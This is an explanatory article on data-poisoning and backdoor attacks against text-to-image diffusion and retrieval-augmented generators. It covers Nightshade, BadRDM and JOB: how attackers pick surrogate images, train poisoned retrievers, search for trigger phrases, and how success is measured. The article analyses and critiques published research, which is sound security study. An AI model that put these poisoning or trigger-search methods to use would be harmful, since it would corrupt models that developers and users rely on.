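# Data poisoning of text-to-image diffusion models: how attackers obtain target images and what an attack costs

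## What is data poisoning of an image generator, and what are surrogates?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, is a widely used example. Developers train these models on captioned images that crawlers collect from the web. LAION-5B, the training set for one version of Stable Diffusion, holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs, too many for anyone to look through by hand.

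Data poisoning takes advantage of this. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The trained model then does something its developer never intended, such as drawing a cat when a user asks for a dog. To cause this mistake, an attacker needs pictures of cats. Pictures used this way are called surrogate target data, or surrogates. They work because of how a model learns to connect words with images.

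### How a caption comes to steer a picture

Training begins by ruining a picture. As Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain, the procedure adds random noise to a training image step by step (1,000 steps in one influential early design) until only noise remains. A formula gives the result at any step t directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

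Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is the random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from near 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t and must estimate ε. If it does this well at every noise level, it can run the process backwards, starting from pure noise and repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it until a picture appears.

The caption enters as one more input. In Stable Diffusion, as Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, describe it, a text encoder converts the caption into a numerical representation c. An image encoder compresses the picture, so that the noise goes onto a smaller version of it. A third component, a network of the type called a U-Net, predicts the noise from the noisy picture, the step and c. Layers known as cross-attention relate parts of the picture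 to words in the caption. Training adjusts the weights so as to shrink the average of this squared error:

‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. At generation time the user's prompt takes the caption's place.

This error does not measure whether the caption is true. If a picture of a cat has a caption about a dog, training still moves the weights towards recovering a cat when the text mentions a dog. A squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average over everything compatible with the inputs, so each mislabelled cat shifts the average for "dog" a little. One such pair among thousands hardly matters, but several hundred may. The effect should be strongest at high noise levels, where almost none of the picture is visible and the caption is nearly the only clue to its content.

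In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated that, in ordinary, unpoisoned training, a model needs between 200 and 600 images of a concept to imitate it recognisably, depending on the domain and the model. They took sets of 400 artists' styles or famous faces, counted each one's images in the training data of three Stable Diffusion versions, and generated 1,000 pictures per concept to find the count at which a recognisable likeness appeared. The estimate is observational because retraining models with different counts would have cost around $10 million for a single well-represented concept, they estimated. They instead assumed that one person's face with 300 training images can stand in for another's. The study also measured learning a concept, not overwriting one. Still, it suggests that hundreds of images can be enough to teach a concept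 to a model trained on billions of image-text pairs.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports how often concepts appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set of 600 million image-text pairs. More than 92% of the concepts counted each appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the dataset. Poison aimed at a single word competes mainly with the clean images for that word and closely related words, so the rest of the dataset matters little.

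### Embeddings and CLIP

The representation c is an embedding, a list of numbers that places a piece of text in a space where related items lie close together. CLIP is a model that embeds both text and images, with a separate encoder for each. Its training pulls the embeddings of matching text-image pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so a photograph of a cat ends up nearer to the word "cat" than to "dog".

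The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The score reflects associations that CLIP picked up from its own training pairs, so a high value is evidence that a caption fits a picture, and no more than that.

Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder. Dataset curators use CLIP or a similar model to discard images that match their captions poorly, retrieval systems use CLIP to find pictures that suit a prompt, and researchers use it to decide whether an attack worked. The same kind of score can therefore be used to select an attacker's images, filter them and evaluate the result, which is a good reason to use human raters as well.

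### Where an attacker can intervene

The most remote opportunity to poison a model is its pretraining data, the huge collection from which it first learns. The attacker must publish captioned images where a crawler will pick them up, and enough of them must pass the curators' filters. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-text pairs and has an open-source image model to work with, but has no access to the victim's training or deployment. Such an attacker doesn't know which sites the crawler will visit or when, so some of the poisoned images probably won't reach the training data.

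An attacker can also poison a model when someone fine-tunes it. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU hours, or $600,000, to train, and most people who want a custom model start from a published one and train it further on a smaller dataset. The attacker must get samples into that dataset, either by posting them where the trainer gathers new material or by offering a ready-made collection that the trainer downloads. A given number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share of a small dataset, but the attacker has to overcome what the model has already learned about a concept such as a dog. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, a targeted concept had on average 2,260 related clean samples in the training data of a model they trained from scratch, and 986,000 in the data used to pretrain the models they updated.

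The last route bypasses the generator's training. Retrieval-augmented diffusion models look up related pictures in a database each time they generate, and use those pictures as extra input. The attacker must place images in the database and make the system retrieve them for the right prompts. *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) introduces BadRDM, in which the attacker alters the retriever, the component that looks up pictures, and then publishes it along with the database. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* introduces a later attack, JOB, which treats the victim's system as a black box. It adds a few images of the target class to the database and searches for an input phrase that makes the system retrieve them.

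Data poisoning differs from what NIST calls model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) changed the diffusion process, either while training a model or while fine-tuning a clean one. An attacker can't make this change by posting images online. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes their method as a modified version of the forward process, which adds noise to images.

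The literature does not reliably distinguish data poisoning from model tampering. Zhai and colleagues use "data poisoning" in their title, but their attacker runs the training, adding terms to the loss and using a frozen clean model as a teacher. The attacker then releases the model as a seemingly harmless download or returns it to a client who outsourced the training. BadRDM combines poisoned images with a tampered retriever, but leaves the generator untouched. Model tampering is also a realistic threat because, as Truong and colleagues point out, platforms such as Hugging Face make it easy to spread a manipulated model. But a claim that an attack needs very few samples is much less significant when the attacker also wrote the loss function.

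### Triggers and labels

Many of these attacks install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine attacks, sorts the possible targets of the hidden behaviour into five kinds: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the output, an added object, a replaced object and an added style.

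Poisoning doesn't require a trigger, though. An attacker can also corrupt an ordinary word, as Nightshade does, so that every prompt containing "dog" produces a cat. This affects more users than a backdoor would, and the developer is more likely to notice it.

Attacks also differ in how suspicious each sample looks. In dirty-label poisoning, the caption visibly contradicts the image, as when a picture of a cat has a caption about a dog. Both a human reviewer and an alignment filter have a fair chance of catching this. In clean-label poisoning, the caption and image appear to match. The image might be a real photograph of a dog, with pixel changes too slight to notice that move its embedding towards that of a cat. NIST uses "clean-label" more strictly, for attacks in which the attacker has no control over the labels. That definition makes sense for malware classifiers, where antivirus software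 assigns the labels, but it fits web images less well because the person who posts a picture usually writes the caption too. For image generators, it is therefore more useful to classify attacks by whether the caption and image appear to match.

### What a surrogate is

For the attacker who wants "dog" to yield cats, the surrogates are the cat pictures, which stand for the content the attacker wants the model to produce. Fang and colleagues call theirs "toxicity surrogates", which suggests offensive material, but the technique is the same for harmless images such as cats.

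An attacker can photograph cats, download pictures of them, produce pictures with another image generator, or select them from an existing dataset. For one of their backdoors, which swaps one object for another, Zhai and colleagues selected at most 500 samples of the two objects from LAION and edited the captions.

Attacks use surrogates in different ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the cat picture a dog caption and adds the pair to the training data, so the surrogate becomes part of a poisoned sample. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker uses the cat picture as a reference while altering a photograph of a dog, then publishes the altered photograph. The cat picture may never leave the attacker's computer. In BadRDM, the surrogates define a region of embedding space, and the attacker trains the retriever to send triggered prompts there. The number of surrogates can therefore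 be larger or smaller than the number of poisoned samples.

A surrogate *model*, by contrast, is a model that an attacker may use to prepare the poison when they can't inspect the victim's model. The attacker hopes that the effect carries over to the victim's model, a property that NIST and others call transferability. The two terms are easy to confuse because the same image model can both generate surrogates and serve as a surrogate model. In Nightshade, the attacker uses an open image model to generate pictures of a cat, which are the surrogates, and then uses that model's image encoder to work out the pixel changes. If the victim runs a different model, the open model is also a surrogate model.

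"Augmentation" also has two meanings. In generative augmentation, the attacker uses an image generator to produce more surrogates from a description or a few examples. Fang and colleagues do this because many different pictures fit any one sentence, so a single picture is an unreliable guide to what the sentence means. They generate images repeatedly from the target description and keep those whose embeddings lie closest to it. In trainer-side augmentation, the victim crops, flips, compresses or otherwise alters images during training, usually to help the model handle variation better. The same alterations apply to clean and poisoned images. They don't add pictures of new subjects, and they may blur the fine pixel changes that some clean-label poison relies on.

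### Counting poison and scoring success

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples. The poison rate, which Lin and colleagues call the poisoning ratio, is that number divided by the size of the whole dataset. The two can give very different impressions of the same attack. Take 100 poisoned samples:

100 / 10,000 = 0.01 = 1%

100 / 100,000,000 = 0.000001 = 0.0001%

The attacker has done the same work in both cases, but the poisoning rates differ by a factor of 10,000. A low rate may therefore only mean that the dataset is large, and a small number of poisoned images may still be a large share of a small fine-tuning set.

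Sometimes it is more informative to compare the number of poisoned samples with the number of clean samples related to the targeted concept. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million image-text pairs, they added 500 mislabelled samples for the concept under attack, or 0.05% of the dataset. But an average target concept had only 2,260 related clean samples, and 500 is about 22% of that number, which makes the attack's success much less surprising.

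Attack success rate is the share of test images that a specified judge finds to show the attacker's intended content. For that same attack, the rate was 82% with human raters and 77% with a CLIP classifier. Shan and colleagues use a looser definition. Their classifier version counts any image that the classifier assigns to a concept other than the one in the prompt, and their human version counts any image that raters call "not accurate at all" or "not very accurate" for the prompt. An image of a badly deformed dog could therefore count as a success under either version without resembling a cat. Even clean models have a "success rate" of up to 8% under the classifier version, because they sometimes fail to produce what the prompt describes.

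Other experiments use different criteria for success. The attacker in BadRDM wants images that belong to one chosen category or closely fit one chosen description, which is harder than making the requested object disappear. For replaced objects, Lin and colleagues use two automatic judges, the multimodal model GPT-4o and a vision transformer, which is a type of image classifier. For backdoors that produce one fixed image, they measure the squared pixel difference from that image. Success rates show which attack is stronger only when the task, judge and clean baseline are the same, which in practice usually means within a single paper.

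## How can a few images in a database control what a generator produces?

When an attacker poisons training data, clean pictures of the same concept dilute the effect. Retrieval removes most of that dilution because a retrieval-augmented diffusion model uses only a handful of pictures from its database for each prompt. If the attacker's pictures make up that handful, the millions of others don't affect the output.

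### How a generator uses retrieved pictures

A generator that can look up a tiger doesn't have to store everything about tigers in its weights, so it can be smaller and cheaper to train. BadRDM and JOB both attack RDM, a design that Andreas Blattmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each prompt, RDM goes through these steps:

1. The retriever, a CLIP model, converts the prompt q into an embedding e_q.
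2. The retriever computes the cosine similarity between e_q and the embedding of every picture in the database, and returns the k pictures with the highest scores. In the main attack experiments k is 4.
3. At each step of noise removal, the generator's cross-attention layers receive the embeddings of the k pictures along with the embedding of the prompt.

The network's noise estimate is therefore

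ε_θ(x_t, t, e_q, e_1, …, e_k)

where x_t is the noisy picture at step t and e_1 to e_k are the embeddings of the retrieved pictures. The generator doesn't receive their pixels, so it tends to reproduce their subject and not the exact picture. The same embeddings enter at every step, so their influence accumulates as the image takes shape.

*PixARG* (2026) describes two other systems. KNN-Diffusion also conditions on the prompt and its k nearest pictures, and Re-Imagen retrieves pictures together with their captions. An operator can move RDM or KNN-Diffusion to a new visual domain just by replacing the database, which gives people a reason to install databases that someone else has built.

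Newer systems don't always search with the user's own words. *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with existing image models and needs no retrieval-specific training. A vision-language model compares the first generated image with the prompt, identifies what is missing and retrieves pictures of it. *AR-RAG* (2025) describes related methods that repeatedly refine the retrieved pictures after a multimodal model examines the output. In such systems, a trigger in the prompt may never reach the search, so results for RDM may not apply to them.

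### How BadRDM redirects the search

In BadRDM, the attacker provides retrieval components. Building a large database is expensive, so Fang and colleagues expect people with limited resources to download the attacker's database and retriever together. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's generator.

The experiments cover two tasks. In class-conditional generation, every prompt is the same template filled in with a category name, and the target is a category. In text-to-image generation, prompts are free text, and the target is a sentence.

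The attacker first needs surrogates. For a category, the attacker selects them from pictures already in the database. For a sentence, the attacker generates them with Stable Diffusion and inserts them. The attacker then averages the surrogates' embeddings into a single target point, e_tar, and fine-tunes the retriever's text encoder until any caption with the trigger attached lands near that point. The loss that does this is

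L_poi = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ S(e_tar, e_t′i) / ( S(e_tar, e_t′i) + Σ_j S(e_vj, e_t′i) ) ]

S(e_v, e_t) = exp( sim(e_v, e_t) / τ )

Here N is the batch size, and both sums run from 1 to N. t′i is the i-th caption with the trigger attached, and e_t′i is its embedding. The e_vj are the embeddings of comparison images, including the one that really belongs to the caption, and sim is cosine similarity. The temperature τ, which Fang and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much a difference in similarity counts. At that setting, raising the similarity by 0.1 multiplies S by about 2.7.

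The fraction inside the logarithm is the target's share of the total score. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

Suppose the caption describes a dog and the target is a cat. Before training, the triggered caption has a similarity of 0.2 to the target, 0.3 to its own dog photograph and 0.1 to an unrelated picture. For this one caption the loss is

S values: e² ≈ 7.39, e³ ≈ 20.09, e¹ ≈ 2.72

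7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09 + 2.72) ≈ 0.245

−log 0.245 ≈ 1.41

Now suppose that training has raised the similarity to the target to 0.5 and lowered the similarity to the dog photograph to 0.1, while the unrelated picture stays at 0.1:

S values: e⁵ ≈ 148.41, e¹ ≈ 2.72, e¹ ≈ 2.72

148.41 / (148.41 + 2.72 + 2.72) ≈ 0.965

−log 0.965 ≈ 0.04

The loss thus rewards the encoder for abandoning the caption's proper meaning as well as for approaching the target. If this were the only loss, the encoder might also become worse at ordinary captions, so Fang and colleagues add a utility loss:

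L_benign = −(1/2N) Σ_i log [ S(e_vi, e_ti) / Σ_j S(e_vi, e_tj) ] − (1/2N) Σ_j log [ S(e_vj, e_tj) / Σ_i S(e_vi, e_tj) ]

In this formula t_i is a clean caption and v_i is the picture it belongs to. The first half rewards the encoder when each picture's own caption scores higher than the other captions in the batch. The second half does the same for each caption's own picture. This is the retriever's original training objective, so the attacker is simply continuing normal training alongside the poisoning. The full objective is

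L_benign + λ · L_poi

where λ sets the weight of the poisoning. It starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 in the second half of training.

Fang and colleagues train only the text encoder and freeze the image encoder, mainly to keep training stable. Training still collapsed once or twice during the project, and they had to restart those runs. Freezing the image encoder also leaves the embeddings of the database images unchanged. Only the prompt's embedding changes, and the change is large only when the trigger is present.

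### What BadRDM achieved

Fang and colleagues used 500,000 image-text pairs from CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images, for fine-tuning. The database was the training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for the class task and 20 million crops from the OpenImages dataset for the text task. They attacked ten categories, such as tents and pelicans, and ten sentences, mostly describing everyday scenes such as a street in the rain. They used four surrogates for each target, so the poison rate for one target in the text task was 0.00002%.

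For the class task, a ResNet-50 image classifier checked whether the output belonged to the target category, and for the text task, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL checked whether the picture matched the target sentence. The quality measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means better quality.

| Method | Success, class task | Success, text task | FID, class task | FID, text task |
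|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.25% | 0.54% | 20.75 | 22.09 |
| PoiMM | 60.7% | 67.4% | 19.52 | 20.44 |
| "BadT2I" (Struppek) | 62.1% | 51.9% | 21.73 | 18.92 |
| BadCM | 54.1% | 68.9% | 19.27 | 24.20 |
| BadRDM | 90.9% | 96.4% | 19.13 | 21.59 |

The baseline label "BadT2I" in Fang and colleagues' table is misleading. BadT2I is Zhai and colleagues' attack, which fine-tunes the diffusion model itself. For this baseline, however, Fang and colleagues cite a paper by Struppek and colleagues, whose method poisons a text encoder and is usually called Rickrolling the Artist. The table therefore doesn't show how Zhai and colleagues' attack compares with BadRDM.

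BadRDM beat the best baseline by 29 percentage points on the class task and 28 on the text task. Fang and colleagues adapted these baselines from attacks on models that embed text and images, giving them BadRDM's surrogates as targets and applying them to the retriever. The margin therefore shows that BadRDM's training recipe suits this task better than methods other researchers designed for somewhat different ones. The clean system, which almost never produced the target, is a more informative comparison.

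In the text task, pictures from triggered prompts also matched the attacker's target sentence about as closely as pictures from clean prompts matched their own prompts, with average CLIP similarities of 0.305 and 0.304. In the class task, attacked pictures scored 0.674 against the target category, twice what clean pictures scored against their own descriptions. That gap is oddly large even for a successful attack, which makes the score harder to interpret, so the classifier's results are safer evidence for this task.

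The poisoned system generated images from clean prompts at least as well as the original, as measured by FID and CLIP similarity to the prompt. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the utility loss, which improves retrieval in general. When they removed it, attack success hardly changed (96.7%), but FID on the text task worsened from 21.59 to 22.46. The comparison with the original system somewhat favors BadRDM, because only the poisoned retriever had extra training on half a million pairs. A retriever with the same extra training and no poison would be a fairer control, and it might score better than either. Either way, someone who checks a downloaded retriever by trying ordinary prompts will see good pictures and perhaps an improvement.

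The attack also worked in several other configurations:

- With three other retriever models in place of CLIP (ALIGN, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP), success on the class task stayed between 91% and 92%.
- With up to 16 triggers in the same retriever, success on the text task stayed above 95%.
- With common phrases as triggers, success on the text task was about 98%. This makes it possible for a user to activate the backdoor by accident.
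- With a version of RDM that receives only the retrieved pictures and not the prompt, success was 90.2% on the class task and 95.5% on the text task.

Fang and colleagues ran each experiment only once and averaged the results over ten targets per task. Differences of a point or two between configurations may therefore be noise, but the difference between 0.5% and 96% is too large to be noise.

### What "four images" leaves out

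BadRDM requires the attacker to supply the retriever that the victim installs, as well as add four images to the database, so it is harder to carry out than the poison count suggests. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned database with a clean retriever would not work. A clean text encoder has not been trained to connect the trigger with the surrogates, so a dog prompt containing the trigger would still retrieve images of dogs.

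The reverse test used the poisoned retriever with a database that contained none of the inserted surrogates. Success on the text task fell from 96.4% to 81.2%, so the four surrogates contributed about 15 percentage points and the retriever accounted for most of the effect. The attack can work without surrogates because the trigger moves the prompt into a region of embedding space where a database of 20 million pictures probably already has something suitable. If the target is a tiger in a forest, the retriever will find other tigers. Surrogates would presumably matter more for a target that the database lacks.

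This also explains why success remained high when Fang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved pictures from 1 to 32. When 32 pictures are retrieved, at most an eighth of them can be the four surrogates, but the neighbours retrieved with them tend to show similar things. A separate measurement of the poisoned retriever found that nearly 90% of the pictures it returned for triggered prompts were surrogates.

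For the class task, "four images" describes the attacker's intervention even less accurately, because the attacker alters the text encoder's weights and doesn't need to add any pictures to the database. The four images are surrogates that the attacker picks from ImageNet pictures already in the database and uses to compute e_tar. Training the altered weights took 500,000 image-text pairs. Those pairs can be clean and public, so they are easy to obtain, but the attack requires them.

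BadRDM assumes that the victim will install the attacker's retriever. Fang and colleagues defend this assumption by citing published attacks on retrieval-augmented language models, where the adversary may also manipulate both the retriever and the database. They add that a provider could release only the pictures' embeddings, which saves storage and leaves the user no pictures to inspect. Both points are fair, but a user could easily avoid the attack if the attacker started from the public CLIP model. RDM uses a standard CLIP model as its retriever and BadRDM leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the user could search the attacker's database with the original CLIP text encoder and get normal results. The threat is therefore greatest when a provider offers a custom retriever as an improvement, and BadRDM's clean-prompt scores would make that offer look credible.

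### JOB: poisoning the database and searching for a phrase

JOB, the attack in *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, doesn't require the attacker to supply the retriever. The attacker can only add pictures to the database and submit prompts. Because the retriever is fixed, the attacker can't train it to give an arbitrary trigger a new meaning and has to find a phrase that already has the desired effect.

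The attacker generates candidate pictures of the target class with Stable Diffusion v1.5, then uses a CLIP model to select those closest to a plain description of the class, similar to the selection in BadRDM's text task. The attacker inserts as many pictures into the database as the system retrieves.

The search for a phrase uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. A small neural network proposes a short English phrase, and the attacker attaches it to a variety of ordinary prompts and submits them. The attacker then scores each result. Two of the rewards are average cosine similarities:

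R_ret = (1/|A|) Σ_v∈A sim(e_q′, e_v)

R_gen = (1/|A|) Σ_v∈A sim(e_g, e_v)

A is the set of inserted pictures, e_v is the embedding of one of them, e_q′ is the embedding of the prompt with the phrase attached, and e_g is the embedding of the picture that the system generated. R_ret is high when the prompt lies close to the inserted pictures, which makes the retriever more likely to return them. R_gen is high when the output resembles them. A third reward, with a weight of 0.2, favours phrases that the language model GPT-2 finds fluent, so that the prompt looks natural. If R is the combined reward and π(x) is the probability that the network proposes phrase x, the loss is

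−R · ln π(x)

Reducing this loss makes phrases with high rewards more probable. The search ran for 1,000 iterations per target class.

The reward for generation addresses what the paper calls a knowledge conflict. If the retrieved pictures show cats while the prompt still asks for a dog, the generator may follow the prompt, so an attack that controls only retrieval can fail. JOB therefore searches for a phrase that influences both retrieval and generation.

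The attack is black-box, but the test conditions helped the attacker. The attacker computes R_ret using embeddings from their own CLIP model, a surrogate for the hidden retriever. RDM's retriever is also a CLIP model, so the search might work less well against a different kind of retriever.

### What JOB achieved

JOB's experiments used 15 target classes and a database of 50,000 pictures from OpenImages. The attacker inserted four pictures per class, or 60 in total. The supplement to *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* describes this as fewer than 0.1% of the database, but 60 / 50,000 is 0.12%. For a single target the rate is 0.008%. BadRDM also inserts four pictures on the text task, but into a database of 20 million, so JOB's rate is 400 times higher. JOB's pictures had far fewer competitors, and success in a database as large as BadRDM's would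 be a harder test.

JOB has two success rates, one for retrieving the poisoned pictures and one for generating the target when retrieval succeeds. On prompts covering 40 classes that the phrase search had not used, the rates were 76.5% and 54.1% with one sampling procedure, and 80.9% and 59.8% with another. The second procedure therefore produced the target in about 48% of all attempts (0.809 × 0.598). That is far below BadRDM's 90.9%, as one would expect, because JOB's attacker can't alter the retriever.

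Adding the name of the target class to a prompt neither retrieved the inserted pictures nor produced the target, and an explicit instruction written by GPT-5 also failed. But automatic searches adapted from attacks on language models came fairly close to JOB, so the vulnerability evidently doesn't depend on JOB's particular search method. On text-to-image generation with 20 target captions, the best of these searches achieved 72.7% for retrieval and 49.7% for generation, compared with 78.1% and 57.4% for JOB.

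These text-to-image results do not include attack success rates for the system with a clean database. The published phrases describe the target's colours, markings or surroundings without naming it, so a clean system might sometimes draw the target because the prompt hints at it. It is therefore unclear how much of the 57.4% comes from the inserted pictures and how much from the wording.

BadRDM performed much worse in the same experiments than in its own paper. On the text task with the same sampling procedure, it achieved 70.5% for retrieval but only 40.4% for generation, while Fang and colleagues reported 96.4% overall. Accuracy on clean prompts also fell from 61.8% to 54.6%, whereas Fang and colleagues found no loss of quality.

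JOB attributes the low generation rate to the knowledge conflict, but the choice of text encoder may also matter. In Fang and colleagues' description of RDM, the retriever's text encoder also produces the generator's prompt embedding. If that encoder is poisoned, the trigger shifts both the retrieved images and the prompt embedding towards the target, so there is little conflict. The conflict appears when the generator gets its prompt embedding from a separate, clean encoder. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two evaluations, but they also used different databases and targets. BadRDM's 96.4% is best read as what the attack can achieve in a favourable configuration.

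JOB was also more sensitive to how many pictures the system retrieves. Success peaked when the system retrieved four, the same number the attacker had inserted, and declined when it retrieved more, because unrelated pictures filled the extra places. BadRDM's poisoned encoder avoids this by moving the prompt close to many suitable pictures. An operator could therefore weaken JOB somewhat by retrieving more pictures per prompt.

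The attack is less certain to work on systems other than RDM. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* reports tests on two commercial services, with generation rates of 49.6% for Stability.ai and 40.3% for DALL·E 3. The experiments simulated a poisoned database, rather than poisoning one belonging to either company, and converted the retrieved embeddings into captions from which the services generated images. They show that these services will generate images based on poisoned context once they receive it, but not that an outsider could insert that context. JOB can't begin without write access to the database.

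## Which images make good surrogates, and does generating more of them help?

BadRDM and JOB both use only four surrogates per target, so one bad image matters. In BadRDM, it makes up a quarter of the average that the retriever is trained toward. Fang and colleagues therefore choose their surrogates carefully, using one method when the target is a category and another when it is a sentence. They also tested simpler methods.

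### Selecting pictures of a category

ImageNet contains roughly 1,300 training pictures per category. In the pelican category, for example, some pictures will show a single bird filling the frame, while in others the bird may be tiny. Fang and colleagues keep only the four pictures that an auxiliary classifier, DenseNet-121, identifies with the highest confidence, rather than averaging the embeddings of all the pictures or of a random batch.

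They measure certainty by entropy, which is low when a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one category and high when it spreads the probability over several. If the classifier gives category c the probability p_c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c · log₂ p_c

Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and processes three pictures from the cat category:

cat 0.99, dog 0.01: H ≈ 0.08

cat 0.60, dog 0.40: H ≈ 0.97

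cat 0.50, dog 0.50: H = 1

Minimum-entropy selection favours the first picture. The attacker computes the entropy, H, for every picture in the target category and keeps the four pictures with the lowest values. H can't exceed 1 bit with two categories, and it can reach about 10 bits with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Entropy measures certainty, not correctness. A picture with probabilities of 0.01 for cat and 0.99 for dog also has an entropy of 0.08, so a dog photograph mislabeled "cat" could rank near the top. Searching only within the target category makes this unlikely if the dataset's labels are right.

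The argument for the method has two steps. Fang and colleagues first claim that easily recognised pictures contain more of the features typical of their category, an idea they take from research on condensing a training set into a few examples. They then infer that these pictures occupy a distinct region of the retriever's embedding space, where most neighbours also belong to the category. The second step is less secure, because the certainty comes from DenseNet and the embedding space from CLIP. The results are at least consistent with it:

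| What the retriever aims at | Attack success | CLIP similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pictures in the category | 75.6% | 0.474 |
| Average of a random batch from the category | 84.8% | 0.642 |
| Average of four minimum-entropy pictures | 90.9% | 0.674 |

Using every picture gave the worst result. An average over 1,300 pictures should locate the centre of a category very precisely, so the centre itself is probably a bad target. In examples from Fang and colleagues, aiming at the average of all pictures worked poorly for trays, and aiming at a random batch worked poorly for frilled-neck lizards. Trays rarely appear in photographs without food or cups on them, so the average tray picture may lie close to pictures of meals. This is speculative, but it would explain why a few clear pictures of trays work better than all of them.

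These success rates are averages over ten categories, so failures in one or two categories can lower them a lot. The 15-point gap between the first and last rows could come from two categories in which the attack almost never worked, and the 6-point gap between the last two rows could come from one. Selection may therefore help little in most categories and a lot in the occasional difficult one. Fang and colleagues also describe the second option only as a randomly sampled batch, so it may differ from the selected set in size as well as quality.

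The models used to select the surrogates and score the results are also similar. DenseNet-121 selects and ResNet-50 scores, but both are convolutional networks whose standard versions were trained on ImageNet's training set, the source of the candidate pictures. DenseNet was therefore probably trained on the candidates and their labels, and some of its confidence may come from memorisation. Pictures that are very easy for DenseNet to classify are also likely to be easy for ResNet. If they lead the generator to draw pelicans in a style that such classifiers recognise easily, measured success will rise even if people recognise the pelicans no more often. This probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point gap, but it could explain part of the 6-point gap between random and selected pictures.

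### Generating pictures of a sentence

A sentence such as "a tiger in the forest" has no ready-made category of images to select from. The simplest surrogate is one picture already paired with the sentence. But that picture also contains details the sentence doesn't mention, such as the tiger's pose or the time of day, and a retriever that targets the picture will target those details too.

Fang and colleagues therefore use Stable Diffusion v1.5 for generative augmentation. In the main experiments, they keep the four pictures whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's embedding.

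The attacker generates several pictures to get variety, but the selection rule scores each one separately, and only on how closely it matches the sentence. Four nearly identical tigers would all pass if each scored well, so how much the four surrogates differ depends on how varied Stable Diffusion's output is.

"Generating more" can mean producing more candidates or keeping more of them as surrogates. Producing more candidates should improve the best picture, but with sharply diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 pictures will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In their tests, Fang and colleagues varied the number of pictures kept.

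### One picture or four?

In the main comparison, a single paired picture gave a success rate of 82.8% and four generated pictures gave 96.4%. Fang and colleagues present this as evidence for generative augmentation. However, the two conditions differ in three ways: the number of pictures, where they came from, and whether anyone selected them. An appendix to the paper helps to separate these, because it varies the number of generated pictures:

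| Surrogates | Attack success | CLIP similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| One paired picture | 82.8% | 0.285 |
| One generated picture | 89.6% | 0.302 |
| Two generated pictures | 91.2% | 0.302 |
| Three generated pictures | 96.9% | 0.309 |
| Four generated pictures | 96.4% | 0.305 |

Replacing the paired picture with a single generated one cuts the failure rate from 17.2% to 10.4%. The number of pictures can't explain this improvement, since both cases use one. Stable Diffusion may illustrate a simple sentence more plainly than an existing picture does, or choosing the best of several candidates may help. Using four generated pictures instead of one cuts the failure rate further, to 3.6%. In percentage points, about half of the total improvement comes from the origin and selection of the picture, and half from using more of them. The extra pictures look more important in relative terms,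 because they remove about 65% of the remaining failures, while switching to a generated picture removes about 40%.

This split depends on how success is measured. The success rates come from Qwen2-VL, which was not used to choose the surrogates. Measured by CLIP similarity, nearly 90% of the improvement from the paired picture to four generated ones comes with the first generated picture. This is unsurprising, because the attacker selected the generated pictures for their closeness to the sentence in a similar embedding space. The Qwen2-VL success rates are therefore better evidence, although they are still based on automatic evaluation.

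If extra surrogates do help, it may be because they fill more of the retrieved results, not because of averaging. BadRDM uses surrogates both to set the retriever's training target and as pictures in the database that can be retrieved. When the system retrieves four pictures, a single surrogate can fill only one of the four places, while four surrogates can fill them all.

With the poisoned retriever, adding the surrogates to a clean database raised success by 15 points without changing the target point, which suggests that the second use matters a great deal. That gain is more than twice the difference between one generated surrogate and four, so having more surrogates to retrieve could account for the entire difference. Testing this would require training the retriever on the average of four pictures, inserting only one of them, and comparing the result with an ordinary one-picture attack.

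The smaller differences in the table come from single runs and are probably noise. There is no obvious reason why three surrogates should work better than four. Fang and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a poison rate of at least 0.00001%, or two pictures in 20 million, for a success rate above 90%. But one picture achieved 89.6%, and a second run could easily put that above 90%.

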